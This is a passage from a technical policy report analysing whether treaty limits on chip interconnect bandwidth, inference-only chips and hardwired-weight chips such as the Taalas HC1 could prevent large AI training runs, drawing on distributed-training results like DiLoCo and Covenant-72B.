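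Loading Llama 405B into the pod would take 75 days at this speed. Scher and Thiergart propose a physical switch that periodically restores the fast connection, for example once every 48 hours. The model would then load in about 16 seconds at 400 gigabits per second. The owner could also use those seconds to exchange gradients, but a pod can do about 28,000 training steps in 48 hours, and nobody has shown that copies of a model can train separately for anywhere near that long. A switch that let data only into the pod would prevent the owner from exchanging gradients during those seconds.

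Pipeline parallelism might avoid the limit, because it sends activations for each token instead of a gradient for each weight. Scher and Thiergart imagine an owner who connects 128 pods in a chain and trains one very deep model across them. The model is only 5,000 numbers wide, which keeps traffic low. At 16 bits per number, a 1 Mb/s connection carries activations for 12.5 tokens per second. With 100-fold compression it would carry them for 1,250, about 1/2,000 of the 2.6 million tokens per second in Llama's training run.

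The factor of 2,000 exaggerates the slowdown, because a much deeper model also needs more arithmetic per token. If each token took 128 times as much arithmetic as in Llama 405B, the same chips could process only about 20,000 tokens per second even with perfect links, and the slow connection would slow training by a factor of 16. But at 1,250 tokens per second, the model would train on only about 40 billion tokens in a year. That is very little for a model with about 50 trillion weights, given that the much smaller Llama 405B trained on 15.6 trillion tokens.

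The limit could also hinder inference. Images and video take up much more bandwidth than text, and Scher and Thiergart suggest that some pods might have to handle only text while others work under closer supervision. Newer language models can also need more bandwidth. DeepSeek-V3 uses about an eleventh as many weights per token as Llama 405B, so if arithmetic is the bottleneck, the same pod could process about 11 times as many input tokens and would need to receive about 930 KB per second. Scher and Thiergart expect that text can be compressed to less than one bit per token, which would bring the figure below 55 KB per second.

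### Exchanging updates less often

Ordinary data parallelism is far too slow over a home internet connection. According to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a survey by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, exchanging each update of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take 8 days at 60 Mb/s, and the whole training run would take 5,000 years.

DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, lets each copy of the model train alone for many steps before the copies exchange anything. Suppose a weight starts at 2.0 in two copies, and after 100 steps it is 2.6 in one and 2.2 in the other. It has moved by 0.4 on average, so simple averaging would set it to 2.4 in both. DiLoCo instead treats the average move as a gradient and passes it to a second optimizer, which also carries forward part of the previous moves. Both copies then continue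 from the resulting weights. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), this approach produces much better models than simple averaging. Exchanging updates every 100 steps instead of every step reduces the total traffic 100-fold.

The copies still have to send all their weights at once at each exchange, so the connection has to handle a large burst of data. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends a different part of the model each time, and the copies keep training while the data travels. Epoch AI reports that this method, combined with 4-bit numbers, needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary data parallelism.

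In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) measured how DiLoCo affects model quality. They trained models of different sizes on the same number of tokens, with ordinary data parallelism and with DiLoCo exchanging updates every 30 steps. The table gives the loss with ordinary data parallelism and the change with DiLoCo.

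| Weights | Loss, ordinary training | DiLoCo, 2 copies | DiLoCo, 4 copies | DiLoCo, 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

The penalty shrinks as models grow, and with two copies it disappears. It rises with the number of copies, which matters for anyone joining many small groups of chips. Epoch AI estimates that going from one copy to eight is like losing a third of the training computation. If the trend continued, 10,000 copies would need about six times as much computation as ordinary training.

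Charles and colleagues also tried intervals of up to 300 steps. Longer intervals raised the loss, but less so in larger models. In a simulation of Llama 405B, ordinary data parallelism needed a connection of 126.5 gigabits per second to keep the chips computing half the time. With an exchange every 300 steps, 0.7 gigabits per second was enough. That is still 700 times the 1 Mb/s limit, but it assumes no compression, which would lower it further.

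Companies with fast links have their own reasons to develop these methods. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes a version in which no copy has to wait for another, so a broken chip delays only its own copy. The Google team simulated 2.4 million chips that each failed once a year on average. A single tightly connected run did useful work 40% of the time, even though it could continue without the failed chips. Splitting it into 16 independent copies raised this to 86%.

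### Compressing the updates

Software can also make each exchange smaller by rounding the numbers to fewer bits or by sending only the largest ones. Each copy stores what it did not send and adds it to its next update, so small changes are delayed instead of lost.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used both techniques to train a 72-billion-weight model, the largest known to have been pre-trained over the internet. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) describes their method, SparseLoCo, which divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits, or 0.22 bits per weight. This is 146 times smaller than a 32-bit gradient and 73 times smaller than a 16-bit one.

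Up to 20 groups took part at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. In each round, they trained for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. Lidin and colleagues put the connections at no more than 500 Mb/s for downloads and 110 Mb/s for uploads, but those speeds are too slow for a 70-second exchange. Each group had to upload about 2 GB and download about 38 GB from the other 19, and the download alone would take ten minutes at 500 Mb/s. The real connections were probably several times faster.

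Nobody trained the same model in a data centre for comparison. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, while Meta's Llama 2 70B, which trained on nearly twice as many tokens, scored 65.6%. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% and Llama 2 70B scored 84.3%. Lidin and colleagues note that the two models also differ in data and training recipes. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these scores show that training over slow links can produce a sound model, but not that it can match current methods.

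Pipeline parallelism also works over the internet. Avraham and colleagues trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights, on 330 machines that joined and left over 40 days. Most had consumer graphics cards, and none had to hold the whole model. The software compressed the data passing between layers about 100-fold, and each machine needed a connection of about 200 Mb/s. For the same computing power, the network processed 63% as many tokens as H100s in a data centre would have, and the loss stayed close to that of a reference run. Epoch AI points out that slow links should hinder the training of wider models less, because doubling a model's width doubles the traffic between layers but quadruples the arithmetic.

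These are the main pre-training runs over the internet so far. The operations follow from the rule of six per weight and token.

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Operations | Traffic between participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 8-bit updates every 100 steps |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ | Compressed updates every step |
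| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | Compressed updates every 30 steps |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3 × 10²² | Compressed activations and gradients, with occasional averaging of weights |

The results have been uneven. In Lidin and colleagues' tests, Consilience scored 24.2% on MMLU, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Training Covenant-72B took about half the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations, and about an eightieth of the computation Meta used for Llama 405B. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet runs used about a thousandth as much computation as frontier runs. It found that they were growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models, but doubted that volunteers could gather enough chips to catch up this decade.

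A shortage of chips would not hold back a large company or a government. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) therefore treats companies that spread a run over several of their own data centres separately from communities that train over the internet. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a run that would draw 10 gigawatts at a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. A company with several sites could lay fast cables between them, so inspectors would have to impose and check any limit on links.

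### Whether a 10,000-fold allowance is enough

Scher and Thiergart had to choose their allowance by multiplying results from separate experiments. DiLoCo had worked with 500 steps between exchanges on a model with 150 million weights, and with 125 steps on one with 1.1 billion, though with slightly worse results. The compression result, a 117-fold reduction, came from fine-tuning. They acknowledged that the two savings might not multiply in this way.

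Covenant-72B has since combined them in pre-training. Exchanging every 30 steps and compressing 73-fold reduced traffic by a factor of about 2,200 compared with sending 16-bit gradients at every step. This is less than a quarter of the allowance of 10,000, but the groups could probably have waited longer between exchanges. With the same compression, exchanging every 137 steps would reach the allowance, and Charles and colleagues' results suggest that large models tolerate such intervals fairly well.

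The next table applies these savings to Llama 405B on 128 pods, each with a 1 Mb/s connection. It assumes that the pods train while they send.

| Method | Saving in traffic | Slowdown from the connection |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | none | about 1,000,000 |
| Covenant-72B's method | 2,200 | 480 |
| Scher and Thiergart's allowance | 10,000 | 105 |
| Covenant-72B's compression, with 500 steps between exchanges | 36,000 | 29 |

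The last row falls well short of the hundredfold penalty that Scher and Thiergart want. Nobody has shown that a large model would train well this way, and using 128 copies would also reduce its quality. The calculation covers only what each pod sends. The average that comes back combines different changes from every pod, so software would have to compress it again to make it as small. Still, the allowance no longer looks like a safe upper bound, and new methods keep appearing, such as the sparse exchange of parameters in *SPICE* (2026).

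A regulator could respond by tightening the limit. If text takes one bit per token, a pod that reads 40,000 tokens per second needs 5 KB per second, 25 times less than the limit. Limiting the connection to that speed would raise the slowdown in the last row from 29 to more than 700. Gradients need so much more bandwidth than text that the regulator could keep up with considerable further progress, as long as someone keeps revising the limit. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) likewise finds that the modelled cost of a large training run rises steeply as links get slower.

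### What one pod can do alone

A slow connection between pods can slow training by at most a factor equal to the number of pods. If exchanging updates takes too long, the owner can train on a single pod, which has all the fast links it needs, and leave the others idle. The slowdown is therefore at most 128-fold with 128 pods and eightfold with eight.

A slow connection between pods does not prevent training within a single pod. A pod's 128 H100s have 10.2 TB of memory, more than the 6.5 TB needed for Llama 405B's standard training state. At 40% of their top speed, they would need more than 23 years to repeat the model's pre-training, but they would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about seven and a half months. They could fine-tune all the model's weights on 100 million tokens in less than two hours. Reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference, needs even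 less traffic between pods than pre-training.

The size of the pod therefore matters as much as the speed of the connection. A pod of 16 H100s can run Llama 405B but would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. However, inference is more efficient on larger pods, which is why Scher and Thiergart chose pods of 128 chips, and larger models need more chips to hold their weights. Manufacturers already sell much larger pods for training. The largest in Rahman's list has 8,960 of Google's TPU v5p chips. At 40% of its top speed, it would perform 10²⁴ operations in about a week and could repeat Llama 405B's pre-training in nine months. If inference came to need pods of that size, limiting the connections between pods would hardly obstruct training.

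Inference might also spread across several pods, for example if a service read prompts on one pod and wrote the replies on another. The KV cache would then have to travel between them. For Llama 405B, the cache takes up about 0.5 MB per token, compared with 17 bits for the token itself, so 40,000 tokens per second would require about 21 GB per second. That is more than 1,500 times the traffic of Scher and Thiergart's economical training run. A regulator would have to forbid this way of organising inference or give up the limit.

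### Switches in the network or limits in the chip

Scher and Thiergart would put the limit in the networking equipment. A switch at the edge of each pod would allow either a normal connection or a very slow one, and inspectors could check its position with cameras and occasional visits, without seeing the owner's code, data or weights. The method would work with chips already in use, and Scher and Thiergart think the equipment could be ready in less than two years.

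Inspectors would also have to make sure that the pod had no other way to communicate. A hidden radio as fast as a 5G phone, at about 500 Mb/s, could carry nearly five times the traffic of the economical training run. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest putting each pod in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. The arrangement is also easy to undo, because a government that left the agreement could restore an ordinary training cluster by replacing the switches.

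The idea grew out of a proposal by Kulp and colleagues in a 2024 report for RAND, an American research institute. They discussed manufacturing chips in a "fixed set", whose members can communicate quickly with each other but not with chips outside the set. This limit would stay with the chips wherever they went, so it would depend less on inspectors and be harder to reverse. But it would apply only to new chips, and the manufacturer would have to choose the size of the set years before anyone knew how many chips inference would need.

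Leaving out the chip-to-chip links would not be enough to enforce a fixed set. Every chip needs some way to load a model, and the H100's connection to its host computer can carry up to 64 GB per second in each direction, thousands of times what the economical training run requires. The chip would have to distinguish permitted from forbidden traffic. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests encrypting the links between accelerators, which could verify how many are connected or cap the number. This makes the fixed set a lock as well, and its strength depends on how well the chip protects its keys from an owner who has it in a laboratory.

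### Restricting research on distributed training

Better training methods weaken any limit on links, so the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants to restrict research into those methods. Article VIII of a draft treaty published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* covers "distributed or decentralized training methods" and methods designed for consumer hardware. An international body would decide which projects to ban and which to let continue under monitoring. Countries could not fund, teach or publish banned research.

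The purpose goes beyond protecting limits on links. The institute's proposed agreement, by Scher and colleagues, relies on finding and monitoring large concentrations of chips, and would restrict research that makes verification harder. If many small groups of chips could train a powerful model together, inspectors would have to find those groups too.

Such a ban would have drawbacks for ordinary data centres, because the same research makes large training runs less vulnerable to broken chips. It would also come too late to suppress the methods behind Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B, which their developers have already published. A treaty could slow further progress, but its limits on links would have to be strict enough to be effective against at least these methods.

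## What inference chips leave out, and attempts to train on them

Several companies sell inference chips that lack some of the parts training normally uses. They left these parts out mainly to save money and power, and people have since trained models on some of the chips.

### Google's first TPU

In 2013, Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data centres. In response, it built TPUv1, a chip for inference, and bought GPUs for training. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes TPUv1. The chip had 65,536 multipliers for 8-bit whole numbers and 32-bit accumulators to add up the products. A fixed circuit applied functions such as ReLU to the sums. The weights were stored in a separate 8 GB memory, which the host computer filled and the chip only read. The chip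 had no direct links to other TPUs.

Even so, an owner could probably have used TPUv1 to compute gradients. The host could have loaded *W*ᵀ or d*Y* in place of the weights, collected the products, and done the remaining arithmetic itself. It would also have had to send the updated weights back to the chip. The largest of the six networks that Jouppi and colleagues tested had 100 million weights, or 100 MB at one byte each, which the connection to the host could carry in less than a hundredth of a second.

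Precision would have been a bigger problem. Eight-bit whole numbers have only 256 evenly spaced values, so if the scale fits the largest gradient, any gradient less than about 1/250 as large rounds to zero. The chip could multiply 16-bit numbers, but only at a quarter of its normal speed. Training on TPUv1 would therefore have been slow and awkward, but physically possible.

### What Google added for training

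Norrie and colleagues report that when Google's engineers turned to training, they had to provide more computation, more memory, wider number formats, more flexible programming, and a way for many chips to work on one model. A single TPUv2, the training chip that followed, would have needed 60 to 400 days to train one of Google's production models. Google therefore gave each chip four links of about 500 gigabits per second and connected 256 chips in a pod. In a 2025 talk, Jouppi ranked these links second among the TPU's key features, after its grid of multipliers.

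TPUv2 multiplied BF16 numbers and added the products in 32 bits. BF16 came from Google's software, which had saved space by keeping only the first 16 bits of 32-bit numbers. TPUv3 used the same parts but had twice as many multipliers and twice the memory, and its pods held 1,024 chips.

Google added these parts for training, but running today's language models uses them too:

| Part added in TPUv2 | Use in training | Use in running language models |
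|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | Fetching weights and stored activations | Fetching weights and the KV cache |
| Floating-point inputs with 32-bit sums | Representing small gradients | Adding up long sums in attention |
| General-purpose arithmetic unit | Derivatives and weight updates | Softmax and normalization |
| Multipliers that can load a transposed matrix | Sending gradients back through a layer | Comparing queries with keys |
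| Fast links between chips | Averaging gradients | Splitting a model that is too large for one chip |

TPUv1 didn't need most of these parts because the networks it ran were small and simple. The six networks that Jouppi and colleagues describe had between 5 and 100 million weights, and none was a transformer. A modern chip that left out the same parts would be poor at inference.

### Google's training and inference chips of 2026

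In April 2026, Google announced two chips at once, the TPU 8t for large-scale pre-training and the TPU 8i for inference. ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes a talk in which Google showed the two chips without their names and asked the audience which was which. The inference chip was the larger one, with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory instead of six. Gupta and Mugazambi give these specifications:

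| | TPU 8t (training) | TPU 8i (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| Speed of that memory | 6.5 TB per second | 8.6 TB per second |
| SRAM | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Peak 4-bit operations per second | 12.6 × 10¹⁵ | 10.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| Chips in a pod | 9,600 | 1,152, of which up to 1,024 are active |
| Speed of links within a pod | Twice the previous generation's | No figure given |

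For the same amount of arithmetic, the inference chip has 1.7 times as much high-bandwidth memory and 3.7 times as much SRAM. The extra SRAM lets it keep more of the KV cache on the chip, so the multipliers spend less time idle during long conversations.

The chips also connect in different patterns. The 8t's pods use a torus, a grid that links each chip directly to its neighbours and wraps around at the edges. This suits training, where much of the traffic passes between neighbours. In models that use only some of their weights for each token, a token's data may have to go to any chip in the pod, so the 8i's pods have more long-distance links. Data can cross an 8i pod of 1,024 chips in at most seven steps, compared with 16 in a torus of the same size.

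This pattern should not prevent training, because chips can average gradients over any network that connects them, although the speed may differ. The 8i has a dedicated circuit for combining results from several cores, and averaging gradients also involves combining results. Google built the circuit to shorten the delay between tokens, so it may be less useful for the much larger transfers in training.

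The 8i lacks a few things that help with training. It has no SparseCore, the 8t's processor for looking up entries in very large tables. Its pods are about a ninth the size of the 8t's. Google describes its new network for linking up to 134,000 chips only in connection with the 8t.

A single 8i pod is still a powerful training machine. Its 1,024 active chips have 295 TB of high-bandwidth memory, about 45 times the size of Llama 405B's standard training state. If they do 8-bit arithmetic at half their 4-bit speed and sustain 40% of that rate, the pod would perform 10²⁴ operations, the draft treaty's limit, in less than six days, and could repeat Llama 405B's pre-training in about seven months. For comparison, Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks* puts the largest group of current Nvidia GPUs connected by fast links at 576.

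No software barrier separates the two chips either. Gupta and Mugazambi write that both "support the full AI lifecycle" and run existing code for the previous generation. Google had some reason to remove circuits that inference does not use, since it said at Hot Chips that idle circuits take up space and part of the power budget. But it also sells the 8i for post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, so the chip does not show how much Google could have removed from one built only for inference.

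Amazon's inference chips have also gained features from training hardware. Its cloud division, AWS, advertises links of 192 GB per second between Inferentia2 chips, a feature it otherwise offers only on more expensive training machines. These links let customers run models too large for one chip. Inferentia2 also supports 16-bit and 32-bit floating-point numbers. Nvidia made even its H20, which was much slower at arithmetic to meet American export rules, with a large memory and fast links. A treaty that required inference chips to have little memory or slow links would therefore make manufacturers remove features their customers pay for.

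### Chips with only SRAM, or with a fixed order of operations

Some inference chips leave out more than Google's or Amazon's do. Groq, an American company, built its first chip with 230 MB of SRAM and no high-bandwidth memory. The SRAM lets the chip fetch weights quickly during text generation, but it holds so little that a large model has to be spread over many chips. Llama 405B's 16-bit weights alone would fill more than 3,500 of them.

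Fine-tuning with plain gradient descent, one sequence at a time, would need about 855 GB, or 3,700 chips, whereas the standard training state would fill about 28,000. Running the model with a single full-length conversation takes slightly more memory than this fine-tuning, since the KV cache adds 68 GB to the weights. An installation large enough for inference at 16 bits would have enough memory for this kind of fine-tuning, though most of its chips would be idle at any moment. Such an installation would also need fast links between thousands of chips, so a regulator would have little room to limit the size of a pod.

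Groq's software plans every movement of data before a program starts, so the chip doesn't have to do so while running. Software can plan training this way too, because a training step repeats the same operations on data of the same size. To train on the chip, an owner would need a compiler (the software that turns a model into instructions for the chip) that accepts training programs.

A chip could instead have an order of operations that no compiler can change. Scher and Thiergart suggest that some existing inference chips may be unfit for training because the order of their operations is inflexible, but they do not name these chips. Their examples of inference chips include Sohu, which the startup Etched announced in 2024 as a chip that runs only transformers. If such a chip always sent the products in attention straight into the softmax circuit, its owner might have to train with forward-only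 methods, which would make pre-training extremely expensive.

Such a design could be a barrier to pre-training, but it would tie the chip to one kind of network. Developers keep changing how attention works, as DeepSeek did when it compressed the keys and values, and a chip with a completely fixed sequence might not run their next model. The startup Taalas restricts its chips even further by fixing the weights themselves in the wiring.

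### Training on Amazon's Inferentia

Amazon sells Inferentia chips for inference and Trainium chips for training. The second-generation Inferentia has the same kind of core as the first Trainium and uses the same software, so Rand (2023), in *Deep Learning Training on AWS Inferentia*, tried running an ordinary training program on both chips.

The model was a vision transformer, which sorts images into categories. It has about 86 million weights at the standard dimensions that Rand used. The program ran a backward pass and updated the weights with Adam, using 16-bit arithmetic. Trainium was faster, but Inferentia was cheaper to rent and, on the smallest machines, did about 39% more training per dollar.

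Rand needed few workarounds. The software took more than ten minutes to compile the model, and at the time it could not train convolutional networks, an older kind of image-recognition network, on these chips. The main hardware difference was in the links, which connected Inferentia chips in a ring and Trainium chips in a torus. The ring could slow gradient exchanges in larger runs.

The test measured only speed. The images were random noise with arbitrary labels, so the model had nothing useful to learn. Rand also warned that other models might run on Trainium but fail on Inferentia. The results show that the chip could carry out every step of training, at a competitive price for a small model, but not what a large run would cost.

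Later evidence about large runs is hard to interpret. Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024) judged that neither Inferentia2 nor the first Trainium, a training chip, had been competitive for training or running frontier models. Because they judged both chips uncompetitive at both tasks, their assessment is little evidence of what Inferentia lost by being an inference chip.

### Training on Apple's Neural Engine

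Apple's Neural Engine, a block of circuits for running neural networks, is a harder test because it has no operation for a backward pass. Apple has included one in iPhone chips since 2017 and Mac chips since 2020. Apps can use it only through Apple's Core ML software, which decides where each part of a model runs. If an app fine-tunes a model through Core ML, the backward pass runs on the GPU or CPU. In 2026, three independent projects bypassed Core ML and trained models on the engine.

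The first came from a developer known as maderix. *ANE Training* explains that the engine itself was capable of training and that only the software prevented it. The project worked out how Apple's undocumented software communicates with the engine, then ran the forward pass and the part of the backward pass that computes d*X* on the engine. The CPU computed the weight gradients and ran Adam.

The biggest obstacle was that Apple's compiler builds the weights into the program as constants, so the obvious approach is to recompile the program after every update. In *Orion* (Kumaresan, 2026), recompiling took 4.2 of the 5.1 seconds in each training step. Apple's software also stopped compiling after about 119 programs, so Kumaresan had to restart the training program after every step.

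The three projects worked around this in different ways. Kumaresan compiled the programs once. After each update, the software unloaded them, overwrote the weight files, and loaded them again, which took half a second instead of 4.2 seconds. maderix avoided reloading by passing the weights to the engine as input data, alongside the activations. The engine could then multiply one input by another, as it must for attention.

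In *Apple Neural Engine*, Bryngelson (2026) also treated the weights as inputs and moved the rest of the training step onto the engine. Bryngelson built the backward pass and the Adam update from operations the engine already has for inference. The weights and Adam's averages stay in memory that the engine can read and write, and the computer sends only new examples and a step size. For the operations Bryngelson tested, the gradients matched the exact ones in direction to four decimal places.

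| Project | Model | Time per step | Weight gradients and Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| maderix | Language models with 109 and 596 million weights | 0.091 and 0.412 seconds | On the CPU |
| Kumaresan | Language model with 110 million weights | 1.3 seconds | On the CPU |
| Bryngelson | Small network that recognises handwritten digits | Not given | On the Neural Engine |

The times are not directly comparable, partly because each of Kumaresan's steps covers four batches.

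All three projects also had to deal with the engine's 16-bit arithmetic. maderix scaled up the error to keep small gradients from rounding to zero. In Kumaresan's runs, some activations grew too large for the format and made the results meaningless, so the software had to cap them. Bryngelson found a similar overflow in one kind of weight gradient on two older generations of Apple's chips. The engine's accumulators helped by adding up 16-bit products with about 32-bit precision.

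Bryngelson's network classified 90.8% of test digits correctly after 300 steps on an M1 chip and 90.7% on an M5. Kumaresan's model trained for 1,000 steps on short children's stories, but neither of its two versions became a useful language model. The version that recompiled at every step lowered its loss from 12.3 to 6.2. The faster version only reached about 9, not far below the 10.4 that a model would score by guessing evenly among its 32,000 tokens. Kumaresan attributes the gap between the two versions to the order of the examples, but that would be an unusually large effect, so reloading the weights may have caused a problem that went unnoticed.

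### The cost of training on these chips

maderix reports that training used only about 5 to 9% of the Neural Engine's top speed. Large training runs on GPUs often reach about 40%, so by this measure the penalty is between four- and eightfold, nowhere near a hundredfold. The CPU did part of the work, which makes the engine look somewhat better than it would alone.

Part of this penalty comes from running a small model on the engine and would also affect inference. When Kumaresan used a 124-million-weight model to write text, the engine produced 170 tokens per second and the CPU 283, because sending each job to the engine adds a fixed delay. Bryngelson likewise found that training the digit network was no faster on the engine than on the CPU or GPU. The delay would matter less for larger operations, but they might run into other limits, such as the size of the engine's fast memory.

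At the speed maderix achieved, one Neural Engine could fine-tune a 596-million-weight model on 100 million tokens in a few days, but would need roughly 20,000 to 40,000 years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Even at its top speed it would need about 1,700 years, so the chip's limited computing power is a far greater barrier to large-scale pre-training than its lack of a backward operation. To pre-train at that scale, an owner would have to combine a huge number of devices over slow links, which none of the three projects tried.

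These cases don't show how efficiently inference chips could train a frontier model. The largest model had 596 million weights, about 1/700 as many as Llama 405B. A run on thousands of inference chips would also depend on the links between them, on software that could recover from broken chips, and on how well the workarounds held up over weeks of training. It might be much less efficient than these small tests suggest, but it might also be more efficient, since a government or large company could put far more work into the software than one or a few developers did.

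### How feasible an inference-only chip looks

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of inference-only chips as medium and estimated that they would take one to four years, but they also wrote that development and testing would take at least two years, which rules out the low end of that range. They were doubtful mainly because the Inferentia experiment suggested that owners could adapt some current inference chips for training with little effort. They concluded that a chip would have to be designed to be inefficient at training before other countries could accept it as evidence that its owner was not conducting large training runs.

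Scher and Thiergart hoped that chips with an inflexible order of operations might be of little use for training. The work on the Neural Engine gives further reason to doubt this. The Neural Engine comes close to that description, because it has no backward operation and runs a program whose sequence of operations is fixed at compilation. But the owner can choose what goes into the program, and Bryngelson put a whole training step into it. To prevent this, a manufacturer would have to build the sequence into the circuits and accept that the chip might not run future models, or use a lock to control which programs the chip accepts.

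## Chips whose weights cannot be rewritten

Every chip described so far lets its owner load new weights, so the owner can store the result of a training step even if the rest of the step is awkward to run. A few designs prevent this by building the weights into the circuits at the factory. The main example is the HC1, a chip from the Canadian startup Taalas that runs only Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

### How a factory fixes a weight

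A factory builds a chip in layers and prints each layer with a patterned plate called a photomask. Mask ROM (read-only memory) stores data in these patterns. *ROMA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual layout, a grid of wires with a transistor at every crossing. If the pattern connects the transistor, the cell reads as 1; otherwise it reads as 0. Each bit needs one transistor, while SRAM usually needs six. In one manufacturing process, a ROM cell took up about a third as much area as an SRAM cell.

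The wiring can also hold the weights. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a system designed this way for GPT-oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI whose 4-bit weights have only 16 possible values. The chip has a region for each value, and each input is wired to the region that matches its weight. The region adds up its inputs and multiplies the total by its value. Suppose the inputs are 1, 4, 5 and 2, and their weights are 2, 3, 2 and 3. The first and third inputs go to the region for 2, and the others to the region for 3. The result is 2 × (1 + 5) + 3 × (4 + 2) = 30, the same as multiplying each input by its weight and adding the results.

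Changing a weight would require moving a wire. Laboratories can cut or join single wires on a finished chip with an ion beam, but changing 8 billion weights at one per second would take about 250 years.

### The Taalas HC1

Taalas launched the HC1 chip in early 2026. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, the company's chief executive, Bajic, reports that it generates about 17,000 tokens per second for a single user. He says it is nearly ten times as fast as the best alternatives, uses a tenth of the power and costs a twentieth as much to build.

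The chip keeps its 8 billion weights in mask ROM, according to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference*. Bajic told the outlet that a single transistor can store four bits and do the multiplication that goes with them, but would not explain how. SRAM beside the ROM stores the KV cache and any adapters.

Taalas has not said how much SRAM the HC1 has, but the chip's 53 billion transistors set a limit. If the weights take up 8 billion of them and all the rest are in six-transistor SRAM cells, the chip has at most about 0.9 GB of rewritable memory. A second set of 8 billion weights would take up 3 GB even at 3 bits each, so the owner could not store a replacement model on the chip.

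Taalas planned a mid-sized reasoning model as its second product, on the same kind of chip, and then a frontier model on a new generation called HC2. Each HC2 chip would hold about 20 billion weights, so a model the size of Llama 405B would need 21 chips.

In August 2026, AMD, a major GPU maker, announced that it would buy Taalas, and it completed the purchase on November 17. *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (Park, 2026), a Korean news report, gives the price as about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion is conditional. AMD plans to develop systems that combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs. The hardwired chips would not stop the owner of such a system from training models on its GPUs.

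### Designs for larger models

Liu and colleagues have laid out and simulated the circuits for a 16-chip system that would run GPT-oss 120B, but have not built it. Hardwiring the model in the most direct way would take more than 200 different sets of photomasks, costing about $6 billion. Their design puts the weights only in the upper layers of wiring, so all 16 chips can share 60 of their roughly 70 masks. They estimate that this cuts the initial cost, including design and testing, to $184 million, and that a new set of weights for the same design would cost $44 million. For other models, they estimate initial costs of $38 million for an 8-billion-weight Llama, $353 million for DeepSeek-V3 and $462 million for Kimi-K2, which has a trillion weights.

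Other researchers have designed ROM chips for phones and robots, usually with weights of very few bits. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) calculate in *BitROM* that, without such low-precision weights, a 7-billion-weight Llama would need more than 1,000 square centimetres of silicon in a chip that multiplies inside ROM. The HC1 holds a slightly larger model in about 8 square centimetres. BitROM stores two weights, each −1, 0 or 1, in every transistor. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the same three values in *TOM* and save space by building no circuitry for the zeros.

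Several of these designs include a small rewritable memory for adapters. Wang and colleagues combine 1.86 GB of ROM with 288 MB of SRAM, which holds adapters and the KV cache. Guan and colleagues expect manufacturers to replace the hardware and its fixed model about once a year, and owners to change the adapters more often. *CHIPSMORE* (2026) similarly puts the original weights in resistive memory, which stores numbers as electrical resistance, and the adapters in SRAM.

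### Which training steps fail

A hardwired chip's weights are fixed in the silicon, so its owner cannot apply a training update to them, even with a perfect gradient. Pre-training Llama 405B took about a million updates, and Taalas needs two months to turn a new set of weights into working cards. At that rate, making new chips for each update in turn would take about 170,000 years.

The backward pass may fail too, because Liu and colleagues' circuit has no path for multiplying by the transposed weights. Its inputs enter through the wires that encode the weights, and its logic gates work in only one direction. A ROM that sends the weights to separate multipliers might allow a backward pass if it could also read them in transposed order.

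If the weights are public, as Llama's are, the owner can get around this second problem by running the backward pass on another chip that has its own copy of the weights. But that chip can then train the model without the hardwired one.

### Training an adapter for a frozen model

Taalas supports fine-tuning by letting customers train an adapter on ordinary GPUs and load it onto the HC1, which adds the adapter's output to the output of its fixed weights. Training would probably work best against the HC1's version of the model, because Taalas rounded the weights to 3 and 6 bits and the adapter has to work with the rounded ones.

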